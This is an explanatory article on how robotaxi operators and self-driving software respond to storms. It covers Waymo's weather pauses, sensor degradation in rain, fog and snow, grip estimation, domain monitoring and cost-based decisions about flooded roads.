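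Waymo stopped in advance of the next storm, announcing on Sunday 22 November that it would pause service throughout the Bay Area from 4 a.m. on Monday. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) lists the company's reasons: forecasts of a severe atmospheric river (a band of moist air that can bring very heavy rain), exceptionally high "king tides", and official safety advice. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had been discussing the forecast with the company for several days.

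By the time the pause began, forecasters expected less rain and wind than Lurie had first warned of, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle. They predicted moderate rain on Tuesday and Wednesday, with gusts of 30 to 40 mph. The tides could still flood low-lying streets, even with little or no rain.

On 24 November, San Francisco recorded its highest November water levels in more than 40 years, according to The Straits Times' *‘King tide’ waves batter California coast, soaking San Francisco* (2026). Parts of the city flooded, and in Pacifica, further down the coast, water partly submerged some cars. But the storm largely spared holiday travel.

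These results support keeping driverless cars away from the waterfront more than they support suspending service across the whole Bay Area. Waymo could perhaps have suspended service only on low-lying coastal streets, but some of the cars stranded on 18 November had been well inland, so relying on a map of coastal floods would have been risky.

Waymo had already stopped service by Monday, the day Lurie advised residents to use for errands and holiday travel before the worst of the weather. Waiting until Monday evening might have preserved most of a day's rides, although forecasters expected some tidal flooding from Monday. Waymo said it also wanted to keep the roads clear for emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. The company promised to return gradually as the weather improved but didn't name a date.

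### Deciding when to resume

During the storm of 18 November, Waymo told riders in its app that service would return "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear" (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The company used the same words when it parked its Los Angeles fleet on 1 December.

Read literally, the message sets two conditions that must both be met. Waymo's return on Christmas Day would not have met the second, because a flash flood watch was still in effect. Waymo may have become stricter since then, or the message may loosely describe a decision that staff make case by case. Waymo also consults local emergency managers about when conditions are safe enough.

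Rain is a poor guide to whether a street is flooded. Water can stay in a dip long after the rain stops, and a king tide can flood a street on a dry day, so someone has to check whether the streets are passable.

A full pause makes it harder to decide when to resume, because parked cars no longer send data from the streets. Staff may know less about local conditions than they did when they stopped the service. The company could have employees drive the flood-prone routes before it resumes service. It could then reopen the higher districts first and add the low-lying ones later, which would fit Waymo's promise of a gradual return.

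It also makes sense to require better weather for resuming service than for continuing it. If a company paused when rain exceeded 7.6 mm/h and resumed as soon as it fell below that rate, a shower that varied between 7 and 8 mm/h would repeatedly stop and restart the service, stranding new passengers each time. The company could avoid this by waiting to resume until the rate had stayed below 2.5 mm/h for an hour. These figures are illustrative, and Waymo has not published its own.

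### Other operators in the Los Angeles storm

Companies in Los Angeles faced the same forecast for the storm of 1 December 2026, so their responses can be compared. The National Weather Service warned of a high risk of life-threatening flooding from 1 a.m. to 10 p.m., and the mayor urged people to stay off the roads, according to Canyon News' *DoorDash Pauses Deliveries In Santa Monica And Westwood During Storm* (2026).

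Waymo parked its robotaxis during a storm in Los Angeles. Serve Robotics, which has hundreds of sidewalk delivery robots in 40 of the city's neighbourhoods, also kept all of them off the streets that day, its government affairs manager told the Los Angeles Times (*As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt*, 2026).

DoorDash, which relies on human couriers, suspended deliveries in only parts of the city. The suspension began on Monday evening, and DoorDash later extended it until at least 9 a.m. on Wednesday wherever an evacuation order or warning applied. Canyon News found that the eight communities on DoorDash's initial list, which the company did not explain, did not match the warning zones for areas burned in recent wildfires. The list included Westwood, which was outside those zones, but omitted Woodland Hills, which borders a burned area.

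Uber kept operating. It offered free rides worth up to $40 to and from emergency shelters and capped its surge pricing in the affected areas. It also said it would follow emergency officials' guidance on whether to suspend service.

The two companies that depend on machines stopped service across the city, while the two that depend mainly on people in the city stayed at least partly open. This may be partly because a human driver can see that a street is flooded and refuse to enter it, but four companies in one storm are too few to establish that. Uber's choice also leaves much of the judgement, and the danger, to individual drivers.

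### The costs of pausing and of staying out

Waymo provides about 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 American cities, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. If rides were split evenly among the cities, a one-day pause in one of them would cancel nearly 4,800 rides. The number in San Francisco is probably higher, because Waymo's service there is one of its older and larger ones.

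Some of those passengers will find another way to travel. In Atlanta and Austin, people book Waymo's cars through the Uber app, where they can presumably get a human driver. Others may drive themselves through the same storm. A pause keeps driverless cars from carrying passengers into dangerous water, but it moves some of the risk to other vehicles. No public figures show how much.

The best evidence of the harm that can come from keeping the cars on the road is from the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, which disabled traffic lights across the city. GSMinfo reports that one stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another held up a fire crew on its way to the burning substation that had caused the outage. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand.

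Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights. That is a plausible explanation for the traffic in general, but it doesn't account for the ambulance, which was stuck behind a robotaxi.

A flood could cause the same kind of failure. Human drivers respond to a flooded junction in different ways, and some turn round, but robotaxis that run the same software may all stop for the same reason and ask remote staff for help at the same time. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of frozen cars during a flood, fire or earthquake. The problem extends beyond Waymo. Semafor reports that at least a hundred driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in April 2026, though not because of the weather.

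During the power cut, Lurie had trouble reaching Waymo to ask it to stop the service, and the company stopped it only after he got through. The talks before the 23 November pause were a clear improvement, because the city and the company reached a decision while the roads were still open.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told Bloomberg in May that a pause was "the responsible and right thing to do" in the short term. But he argued that a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather in the long term because "the world also needs to function in inclement weather". His argument becomes stronger as more people give up their cars and depend on the service.

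Smith also said that Waymo needs more data on flooded roads, probably from a lot of driving, including supervised manual driving. A company collects very little of this data if it parks its whole fleet before every storm. To shorten future pauses, it would have to send out some cars with trained drivers and no passengers, even when people have been told to stay home.

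## Measuring visibility and road grip while driving

A self-driving car has to estimate how far its sensors reach and how well its tyres grip as it drives, because a forecast or a distant rain gauge can't supply either figure for the street ahead. It can estimate its sensors' range continuously, with some error. Grip is harder to estimate because the tyres give little sign of it until the car brakes or turns, and by then the car may already be on ice.

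A camera records light from the scene. Lidar sends out laser light, radar sends out radio waves, and both measure the echoes. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues what can go wrong with each sensor and is the main source for the table below. The row on spray is partly inferred from how rain behaves.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
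|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops on the lens blur the image | Drops weaken the beam and return false echoes | Drops weaken the signal and add clutter |
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Droplets scatter the light on the way out and back | Little effect |
| Falling snow | Flakes hide parts of the scene | Flakes block the beam and return false points | Some weakening and clutter |
| Spray from traffic | Hides the road and vehicles ahead | Can resemble a solid object | Probably a smaller effect |
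| Glare | Overloads parts of the image | Little effect | No effect |
| Dirt or ice on the sensor | Blurs or blocks the view | Blocks part of the scan | Weakens the signal |

The catalogue gives causes and symptoms but not the size of the losses, which have to come from experiments.

### Cameras

Fog dims the light from an object and adds scattered light in front of it, so the object fades into the background. At night, a wet road also reflects headlights into the camera.

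Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, tested cameras in artificial rain on a track in Virginia. They drove towards a red saloon car and a pedestrian dummy, then ran existing recognition models on 1,231 images taken at known distances. Each result received a score $y$, the model's confidence multiplied by how closely its outline matched the real object. They defined the reliable distance as

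$$\max\{x : P(y > y_0) > p_0\}$$

This is the farthest distance $x$ at which the score exceeds a chosen quality $y_0$ with probability above $p_0$. The distance was then averaged over many values of $y_0$ and $p_0$.

In rain at night, five detection models reliably detected a saloon car at average distances ranging from 3.8 to 37.3 metres, depending on the model. A car travelling at 50 km/h on a slippery wet road needs about 32 metres to stop, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a half-second reaction time. Only one model's average detection distance exceeded that.

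The type of object also made a large difference. On a clear day, the best of five models that trace an object's outline averaged 107 metres for the saloon but only 24 metres for the pedestrian dummy.

These general-purpose models had no training on images from the track, so a commercial system should do better. The published examples can't be used to compare rain with dry weather cleanly, because the wet and dry figures come from different tasks. The paper also gives the rainfall as 64 mm/h in one place and as 20 and 40 mm/h in another, which makes it hard to convert the result into a weather limit.

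### Lidar

Lidar performs particularly poorly in fog. Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, placed a pedestrian dummy at eight distances from 3 to 44 metres in an indoor test hall. They measured lidar and radar echoes in rain of 16 and 98 mm/h and in fog with a visibility of 6 and 20 metres. In their model based on these measurements, fog weakened the lidar signal far more than the radar signal, while rain affected the radar slightly more.

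The effect of rain on lidar is less clear. Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, aimed a lidar at a whiteboard, a dummy and a car placed 15, 20 and 40 metres away. They calculated the lidar's maximum range from the strength of the car's echoes.

| Rain | Calculated range | Echo strength from the car | Points on the car | Points on the dummy |
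|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 m | 14 | 1,583 | 613 |
| 2.5 mm/h | 90 m | 2 | 813 | 732 |
| 8 mm/h | 105 m | 7.9 | 1,147 | 716 |
| 16 mm/h | 120 m | 9 | 1,239 | 697 |

The range fell by almost half in light rain and then recovered as the rain got heavier. If rain in the air were the main cause, heavier rain should have reduced the range further. The whiteboard's echo also fell, from 70 to 2, although it was only 15 metres away. Rain at 2.5 mm/h should dim the light by a few percent at most over that distance, according to the formula that Weihmayr and colleagues use. Water on the targets or on the lidar seems a more likely explanation. The 90-metre figure may therefore reflect wet surfaces, and it would be a mistake to use it as the lidar's range in all light rain.

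The dummy returned more points in the rain than in dry weather, even though each echo was weaker. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) reports similar results from an experiment where heavier rain weakened the echoes but barely changed the number of points. Software that checks a lidar by counting points could therefore miss a serious loss of signal.

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five detection models on 2,050 lidar scans from snowy drives in northern Michigan. Snowflakes made up between 0.7 and 28 percent of the points in a scan. All five models detected cars better in the scans with more snow.

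The models tended to detect cars more accurately in snowier scans because the cars in those scans returned more points. Yang and Bos suspect that settled snow made the cars larger and less mirror-like, but they haven't tested this. When they removed the snowflakes from the data, the models' average precision (a score that reflects both missed and false detections) improved by 6.72 percent on average. On a second set of scans, from Canada, accuracy again tended to rise with snowfall, but removing the flakes made almost no difference.

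The study covers only cars, so it provides no reassurance about pedestrians in snow. It also gives reason to doubt any comparison of test drives in "light" and "heavy" weather that doesn't check whether the objects in them were equally easy to detect.

Spray from lorries is still poorly measured, and Weihmayr and colleagues left it for later work. The spray forms a dense cloud that travels with the traffic, so a weather station can't warn of it.

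### Radar

The waves from a car's radar are about 4 millimetres long, thousands of times longer than those of a lidar. Fog droplets are far too small to disturb radar waves much, but raindrops are closer to their size and scatter some of the signal. According to *Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions* (2024), rain and snow can affect radar significantly, while dust and smoke hardly affect it. In a test hall, rain of 98 mm/h produced more radar points than expected within 15 metres.

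*RADE-Net* (2026) presents a detection model that uses only radar. The model outperformed lidar models and camera-lidar models in almost every category of bad weather, but it was poor at detecting pedestrians and bicycles. They reflect little radio energy, larger objects can mask them, and the training data included few of them.

The radar coped well with fog in the test hall, but its task there was simpler. The dummy stood with no traffic around it, and a single recurring radar point counted as a detection, compared with ten points for the lidar. One point shows that something is there but not that it is a person, and in a busy street it might come from a signpost. A car that has only its radar left in thick fog has therefore lost much of its ability to recognise the people most at risk.

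The radar models in *RADE-Net* also scored better in bad weather than in normal weather. Rain can't improve a radar's performance, so the test scenes probably differed in some other way, much as they did in the snow data.

### Combining the sensors

Software that combines the sensors can use one to compensate when another performs poorly. *RAF* (2026) reports that adding lidar to one system based on a camera and radar raised its average precision in bad weather from 41.5 to 66.4 percent. Adding a camera always improved detection in normal weather but sometimes worsened it in bad weather, because the software relied on rain-covered images. To work well, the software therefore has to give a sensor less weight when its data deteriorate.

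*Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025) describes software of this kind. Sensor combinations that included radar did best in fog and snow, while a camera and lidar without radar did much worse in rain and snow. In one scene, the software still detected every object from the camera and radar after the researchers deleted all the lidar's forward returns, though a single scene shows only that such a recovery is possible.

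The benefit depends on the sensors failing at different times. Suppose that each of three sensors misses an object 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. All three then miss it only 0.1 percent of the time. Now suppose that, for 2 percent of the driving time, wet snow covers all three at once. The chance that all of them miss the object rises to

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.021$$

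That is about twenty times what the risk would be if the sensors failed independently, and nearly all of it comes from the snow. Adding a fourth sensor behind the same snow would hardly change the risk.

Sensors can also all fail to detect the same object clearly while they are still working. On a rainy night, glare might hide a pedestrian in dark clothes from the camera, the pedestrian's wet coat might return only a weak lidar echo, and a parked van beside them might mask their radar signal.

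### Finding and cleaning a blocked sensor

A muddy spot on a camera covers the same part of every image while the street moves past, and a patch of snow on a lidar's window leaves the same gap in every scan. Software can look for these fixed patterns. It can also compare sensors with overlapping views. If lidar and radar both detect a van where the camera detects nothing, the camera may need cleaning.

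After cleaning, the software repeats the check. If the gap remains, the car has to treat that part of its view as missing, even if the other sensors are working well. Possenti and colleagues note that software that combines sensor data can hide a sensor's decline without identifying which sensor is at fault. Detections may still look normal after the car has lost its backup.

In 2021, Waymo's *A fog blog* listed water-repellent films, shaped air flow, pulses of air and a wiper among the company's methods for cleaning sensors. By 2025, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* had added heating elements, which the company said keep the sensors clear so that a car doesn't have to pull over. Waymo doesn't say how much snow the heaters can melt or how often cleaning fails.

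Cleaning can't fix every cold-weather fault. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of sensors for railway crossings, notes that extreme cold can impair the lubrication of a rotating lidar and make its materials brittle. Lidars without moving parts may last longer, but there is little long-term evidence of how they hold up in bad weather.

### Estimating visibility

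A car with a detailed map can estimate visibility by checking which mapped landmarks its camera can detect. If the camera detects a road sign 60 metres away but not one at 90 metres, its range for signs is probably somewhere in between. A lorry may be hiding the farther sign, so the software needs to check several landmarks to make an estimate.

Lidar allows a more precise estimate. Fog dims light exponentially, at a rate $\beta$ per metre, so the meteorological optical range (the 5 percent distance) is $V \approx 3/\beta$. After the trip out and back, an echo from a wall at distance $R$ falls to a fraction

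$$q = k\,e^{-2\beta R}$$

of its strength on a clear day. The factor $k$ is the share of the signal that survives any dirt on the lidar's window.

With one wall, the software can't distinguish fog from dirt. With two it can, because dirt weakens both echoes by the same proportion and fog weakens the distant one more:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(q_1/q_2)}{2(R_2 - R_1)}$$

Suppose the echo from a wall 50 metres away has fallen to 16 percent of its clear-day strength, and the echo from a wall 100 metres away to 5 percent. Then $\beta$ is about 0.0116 per metre and the visibility is roughly 260 metres. Putting these values into the first equation gives a $k$ of about 0.5, so the window is also losing half the signal and needs cleaning. The method assumes that both walls are equally wet, since a wet wall may reflect less light than a dry one.

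Waymo calls a visibility of 500 metres "very foggy" and says that 1,300 metres doesn't look foggy at all. If fog dims infrared and visible light equally, a lidar beam sent to an object 200 metres away and back keeps only 9 percent of its light at 500 metres of visibility. At 1,300 metres of visibility it keeps 40 percent, so a lidar can lose more than half its signal even when the air looks clear to a passenger.

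Formulas like these need checking against the actual sensor. When Weihmayr and colleagues fitted a standard fog formula to their lidar, they had to cut the predicted rate of signal loss to about a fifth. Their fog was far thicker than in Waymo's examples, so the correction may not apply on an ordinary foggy street.

Software can measure falling snow by counting the flakes. Yang and Bos identified flakes by picking out lidar points that were isolated from their neighbours, then keeping only those with weak echoes. This measures how much snow is in the air, but the software still has to work out how that affects the detection range. Waymo's software uses the drops on the sensor windows to gauge rain.

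### Recognising wet, snowy and icy roads

To judge the surface ahead, software crops the camera image to the road and passes it to a trained model. The model assigns a probability to each type of surface, such as dry, wet, snowy, slushy or icy. Averaging over several images reduces errors from shadows and passing cars. The software can then look up a cautious range of friction coefficients for the most likely surfaces.

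Subramanian and Büker (2024), in *Study of Contactless Computer Vision-Based Road Condition Estimation Methods*, argue that a self-driving car needs this kind of advance estimate to have time to respond before it reaches the slippery stretch. But they find that the field lacks comprehensive image datasets, and that few methods help a model work on roads unlike those in its training data. Some types of surface also appear in the images more often than others. If only 1 image in 1,000 shows ice, a model that never detects ice is right 99.9 percent of the time but useless for winter driving. Developers should therefore report how much of the ice a model detects separately from its overall accuracy.

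Even a correct label may not be enough to determine grip, because "snow" can mean anything from fresh powder to a polished track. A wet road and a road covered in black ice can also look almost identical. If the model gives a 70 percent chance of water and a 30 percent chance of ice, an average friction coefficient would be too high for the ice, so it is safer to assume ice until there is better evidence.

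Waymo said in 2025 that its software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface. The company reported driving tens of thousands of miles in varied snowy conditions, but gave no figures for how often the software mistakes ice for a wet road.

Snow also hides lane markings. Raj Rajamani, an autonomous vehicle expert at the University of Minnesota, told MPR News (*Waymo is coming to Minneapolis*) that Waymo's cars can still find their position in the lane by comparing lidar data with a digital map. He added that lidar works less well while snow or rain is falling. Both claims are his judgement as an outside expert rather than test results.

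### Estimating grip from wheel slip

When a car brakes, its tyres turn slightly more slowly than the road passes beneath them. Engineers call this difference slip:

$$s = \frac{v - \omega r}{v}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $\omega$ is the wheel's rotation speed in radians per second, and $r$ is the tyre's radius. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the tyre's surface is moving at 9.8, the slip is 2 percent.

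To estimate grip, the software reads the wheel speeds, works out the car's true speed from other sensors, and calculates the difference, called slip. It then estimates the force on the tyres from the brakes or motor and compares it with the slip. A small force produces a small slip on almost any surface, and the amount depends largely on the tyre. Asphalt and ice become easy to tell apart only when the force approaches the maximum ice can supply, because the slip then grows quickly on ice but stays small on asphalt.

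This is why a car learns so little about grip while it cruises. If it brakes at a rate $a$ on a level road without skidding, it has shown only that

$$\mu \ge \frac{a}{g}$$

Gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared shows that the friction coefficient is at least 0.10, which even the ice in the earlier examples can provide. Braking at 3 metres per second squared shows that it is at least 0.31. Taking a bend with a radius of 50 metres at 30 km/h requires about 0.14. Holding a steady speed on a straight road requires much less.

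Measurement errors make weak signals even harder to interpret. If wear reduces a tyre's radius from 300 to 298.5 millimetres, the software's estimate of the wheel's surface speed will be off by 0.5 percent unless it corrects for the wear. That error may be as large as the slip itself.

A car could test the road's grip by braking briefly, provided that nobody is close behind. But the result applies only to the patch of road under its tyres during the test. At 50 km/h the car travels about 14 metres every second, and a shaded corner ahead may be frozen even if the car had plenty of grip during the test.

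The car therefore has to infer ice ahead from other signs. A temperature near freezing makes ice more likely, especially on bridges, which cold air can cool from below. If an image model labels a patch of road as ice at 12 °C, the patch is probably a puddle. But a car's thermometer usually measures the air, and on a clear night the road can be colder than the air.

Software can also calculate a wet road's grip from the weather. Yu and colleagues estimated the depth of water on the road from the rainfall and the road's slope and drainage, then converted the depth into a friction coefficient. Their calculated coefficient fell from 0.8 on a dry road to 0.348 in rain of 16 mm/h. They didn't measure the grip on any road, so worn tyres or a blocked drain could make the real value much lower.

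### Reports from other cars

A car that skids on ice can warn the cars behind it by sending its position, the time and the grip it measured. The warning can cover ice around a corner, which their cameras can't see. Waymo says its cars share their weather data with the rest of the fleet in the city.

The reports are more useful when cars pass more often. Suppose 200 cars cover 2,000 kilometres of streets at an average of 30 km/h. Together they drive 6,000 kilometres an hour, so if they spread out evenly, a car passes each point about every 20 minutes. In that time, water can freeze or a gritting lorry can make an old warning obsolete. The gaps would be much longer on quiet streets at night.

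A lack of warnings is also weak evidence that a road is safe. Fifty cars could cross an icy stretch at a steady speed without any of them using enough grip to detect the ice. It would be better if cars also reported how hard they braked, so the fleet could tell a street with proven grip from one where no car has tested it.

Waymo's accounts from 2021, 2022 and 2025 give no error rates for measuring fog, recognising the road surface or sharing data. The experiments described here used other companies' sensors and research software, so they do not show whether Waymo's cars measure the weather accurately. They do independently confirm, for example, that fog affects lidar far more than radar.

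### Comparing the measurements with the limits

While the car drives, software that monitors its operational design domain compares these estimates with the car's limits. Subramanian and Büker distinguish between a car that is inside its domain, one at risk of leaving it and one already outside. To give the early warning that ISO calls for, a monitor has to detect when the car is at risk.

| What the monitor checks | Possible source on the car | Type of limit |
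|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Lidar echoes and mapped landmarks | Shortest permitted distance |
| Rain | Drops on sensor windows, or a gauge reading sent to the car | Highest rate in mm/h |
| Road surface | Camera images and temperature | Permitted surface types |
| Grip | Slip during braking or turning | Lowest friction coefficient |
| Sensor condition | Gaps in the view and echo strength | Shortest detection range |

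The limits may have to change during a trip. In one design that Subramanian and Büker review, the monitor narrows the domain whenever part of the system deteriorates. If the front camera fails, the monitor removes from the domain every condition in which the car depends on that camera. The car might then be outside its domain in drizzle it could have handled an hour earlier.

Recognition software can fail even in permitted weather, so some monitors also estimate how uncertain its results are. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same image through the model several times, randomly switching off some of the model's internal connections each time. If the answers vary widely, the result is uncertain. Another method compares the image with the training data and flags it if the two differ too much. Neither method is conclusive, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, even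 for a familiar kind of image.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) combine both kinds of evidence for a car that parks itself. They divide rain, fog, snow, light and speed into numerical bands. A network of probabilities combines the current bands with the model's uncertainty and the quality of its training and testing. If rain begins, the network updates its estimate of how much to trust the object detector. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and later data can refine them.

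The researchers also used simulations in this demonstration to learn more exact limits, but some rules in their published example conflict. One rule puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the domain, while another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it in the same light and fog, as long as the rain stays below a certain rate. Someone therefore has to check learned rules before the monitor uses them.

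Monitors can also raise too many false alarms. Subramanian and Büker describe one that checks whether a car's laser data are good enough to work out its position. In a simulation, it was right every time it judged the car to be inside its domain, but only 23.54 percent of its "outside" warnings were correct. The monitor didn't assess weather, but a weather monitor could easily have the same problem.

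A monitor can have such a poor record even if it rarely makes mistakes, because dangerous conditions are uncommon. Suppose a car is outside its domain in 100 of 10,000 checks, and the monitor catches all 100. If it also gives false warnings in 3.3 percent of the other 9,900 checks, or about 327 times, only 23 percent of all its warnings are correct. Requiring several warnings in a row would remove many isolated errors, but each extra check delays the response to real danger. It also wouldn't help with a lasting fault such as a dirty sensor window, which can trigger the same false warning every time.

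## Choosing to go on, slow down or turn back

When a monitor detects that a car is close to one of its limits, the car has to respond while moving. Stopping is often a poor first choice, since a stopped car on a wet road is an obstacle for everyone behind it. In most bad weather, a milder response is enough.

The warning goes to the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. A typical planner compares possible paths several times a second and rejects any that break its limits, which are stricter in bad weather. For example, if fog cuts the detection range to 50 metres on the slippery wet road in the earlier stopping-distance table, the planner rejects every path faster than 40 mph, and the car slows down.

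### Actions short of stopping

| Action | What it gains | What it costs or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lower speed | Shorter stopping distance and more time to measure | Faster traffic may close in from behind |
| Longer gap | Room to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes hard | Other drivers may cut into the gap |
| Gentler braking | Leaves some grip for steering | The car must detect hazards earlier |
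| No lane changes | Saves grip and relies less on side and rear sensors | The car may get stuck or miss its exit |
| Another route | Avoids the hazard | A longer trip, on roads that may also be bad |
| Refusing a road | Avoids the hazard | Somewhere to turn round or wait |

The gap matters because a change in the weather can make a car unsafe even if it keeps the same speed and position. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, analysed a car that is following another on a motorway when rain begins. The rear car needs a gap of at least

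$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a_r} - \frac{v^2}{2a_f}$$

where $v$ is the speed of both cars, $t$ is the rear car's reaction time, and $a_r$ and $a_f$ are the rates at which the rear and front cars can brake.

Suppose one car is following another, both at 100 km/h, and the rear car reacts in half a second. On a dry road, the rear car can brake at 6 metres per second squared and the front car at 7, so the rear car needs a gap of 23 metres. If rain lowers those rates to 3.5 and 5, it needs 47 metres. If the rear car gently slows down by 7 km/h, the gap widens and the gap it needs shrinks to about 31 metres, so it is safe again after roughly five seconds. But if the front car brakes hard just as the rain starts, the rear car would have to brake at about 4.5 metres per second squared, and it can only manage 3.5 on the wet road.

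Fraunhofer's researchers set thresholds for the braking the car has available and the time it needs to become safe again. If the car meets both, it continues. Otherwise it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a minimal risk condition. It would be better to widen the gap to the vehicle ahead before the rain arrives. German learner drivers keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h. At 100 km/h that is 50 metres, which would have been enough here.

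Gentler braking has to start sooner. From 40 mph, a car needs 53 metres to stop if it slows at 3 metres per second squared, but 160 metres at 1 metre per second squared. So a car can only brake gently if it detects hazards from far away, which is harder in bad weather.

Lane changes use grip too. Moving 3.5 metres sideways in four seconds requires a friction coefficient of about 0.14, even with perfectly smooth steering, so a car can't do it on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. If the car takes six seconds, it needs only about 0.06, but it spends longer straddling two lanes.

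Changing route works best before the car passes the last junction before the bad weather. After that, the car may have to make a U-turn or reverse, and it may be unable to do either on a road with a central barrier.

### Narrowing the limits during a trip

Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea of narrowing a car's operational design domain when part of the system deteriorates, in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*. Their software keeps its own copy of the domain and changes it during the trip. The car can keep driving if it is still inside the narrowed domain. Otherwise, it needs some other response.

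*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) summarises an example in which a sensor failure shortens the car's detection range. The car enters a "degraded operation mode", in which it may drive more slowly and still complete its trip. Without such a mode, a minor fault could force the car to stop on a street where it could have driven safely at 20 mph. Colwell's thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, describes a working proof of concept for the university's research car.

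Colwell's method was meant for system failures, but it should also work for weather, because fog shortens a working lidar's range much as a fault would. However, fog can weaken several sensors at once.

The 2026 paper on teleoperation, in which a person drives the car from a distance, takes a more cautious approach. It defines the full domain by what the car can do in its degraded mode. On a narrow mountain road in snow, for example, a car might be able to drive with working lidar but be unable to reach a safe place without it. Runtime restriction would let the car set off and shrink the domain if the lidar failed. The cautious approach would exclude the road from the start. This avoids stranding the car if its lidar fails partway, but it also rules out many trips on which nothing would have failed.

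Later work treats the response to a fault as a design decision. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) distinguishes three policies: normal driving, degraded driving, and a minimal risk manoeuvre only. After a fault, a car needs more working equipment to finish its trip slowly than to pull over. The paper cites Jiang and colleagues (2024), who connected monitoring of the domain with degraded driving, and Aniculăesei and colleagues (2025), who demonstrated a controlled transfer of responsibility when the system reaches its limits.

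Ferreira and Fallahi also check each direction around the car separately. If wet snow covers the sensors on the left side, the car may sense well overall but still be unfit to move into the left lane. The planner could prohibit that manoeuvre and let the car continue straight ahead. Their case study uses invented parameters, so it demonstrates the reasoning but doesn't show how well a real car would perform.

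### Separate thresholds for slowing and resuming

A car needs a stricter threshold for returning to normal driving than for slowing down, just as a company needs one for resuming service after a storm. Engineers call this hysteresis. With a single threshold, measurement errors alone could make the car repeatedly slow down and speed up, which uses some of the tires' grip and confuses the drivers behind.

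The car might slow down when measured visibility falls below 100 metres and speed up only when it rises above 130. If the true visibility is 100 metres and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 metres, about one reading in 740 will be above 130 by chance. At one reading a second, that happens about every 12 minutes. If the car also waits until its readings have stayed above 130 metres for 30 seconds, it will almost never speed up by mistake, provided that the errors are independent.

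With two thresholds, the car's speed depends on its recent history. In a steady visibility of 115 metres, a car that has just come out of thick fog drives slowly, while one that has not yet reached the fog drives normally. The extra caution adds a little time to the trip. It makes sense to apply the delay only when the car speeds up, because slowing down 30 seconds late could cause a crash.

### Comparing the expected costs

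A car can slow down gradually as fog thickens, but entering a flooded road is a yes-or-no decision. The car can make it by comparing the expected loss from each option, as with the fleet's decision to pause.

The figures in this example are invented. A car detects water across the road ahead. A detour costs 1 unit. Driving on costs nothing if the water is passable and 500 units if it is not. If $p$ is the probability that the water is impassable, driving on has an expected cost of $500p$, so the car should refuse when

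$$500p > 1, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.002$$

The threshold is 0.2 percent. A car that is 99 percent sure it can get through should therefore still turn away.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- A detour exists, and it isn't flooded as well.
- Driving through passable water does no damage.
- The company can measure a lost car, a drowned passenger and a five-minute delay in the same unit. If the ratio were 100 instead of 500, the threshold would be 1 percent, and at 5,000 it would be 0.02 percent.
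- The software's probabilities are accurate. To confirm with 95 percent confidence that water it rates as safe is impassable less than 0.2 percent of the time, a company would need about 1,500 such encounters without one impassable flood.
- The car chooses once, with no chance to learn more.

A car can slow down to get a better measurement. Suppose the water initially has a 1 percent chance of being impassable, and a closer look adds a loss of 0.1 units. The look detects 95 percent of impassable floods but gives a false alarm for 5 percent of passable ones. Driving straight on has an expected loss of 5 units, and an immediate detour has a loss of 1. Looking first, then taking the detour only after an alarm, has an expected loss of about 0.41 units.

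The look helps only if it can change the decision. If the initial chance were 10 percent, even a reassuring look would leave it at about 0.6 percent, still above the threshold, so the car should refuse without looking.

Refusing can also be dangerous, because a driver behind may not expect the car to brake. Let $q$ be the chance that refusing causes a rear-end crash, and suppose that such a crash costs 200 units. The car should now refuse only when

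$$p > \frac{1 + 200q}{500}$$

| Chance of a rear-end crash if the car refuses | Refuse when the chance of impassable water exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 4.2% |

The threshold is about 20 times as high with a lorry close behind on a fast wet road as it is on an empty street. The formula probably overstates the difference, because the lorry may also hit the car if deep water stops it abruptly. The car can also reduce $q$ by detecting the water early and braking gently, so an extra 50 metres of warning may help more than a better choice of threshold.

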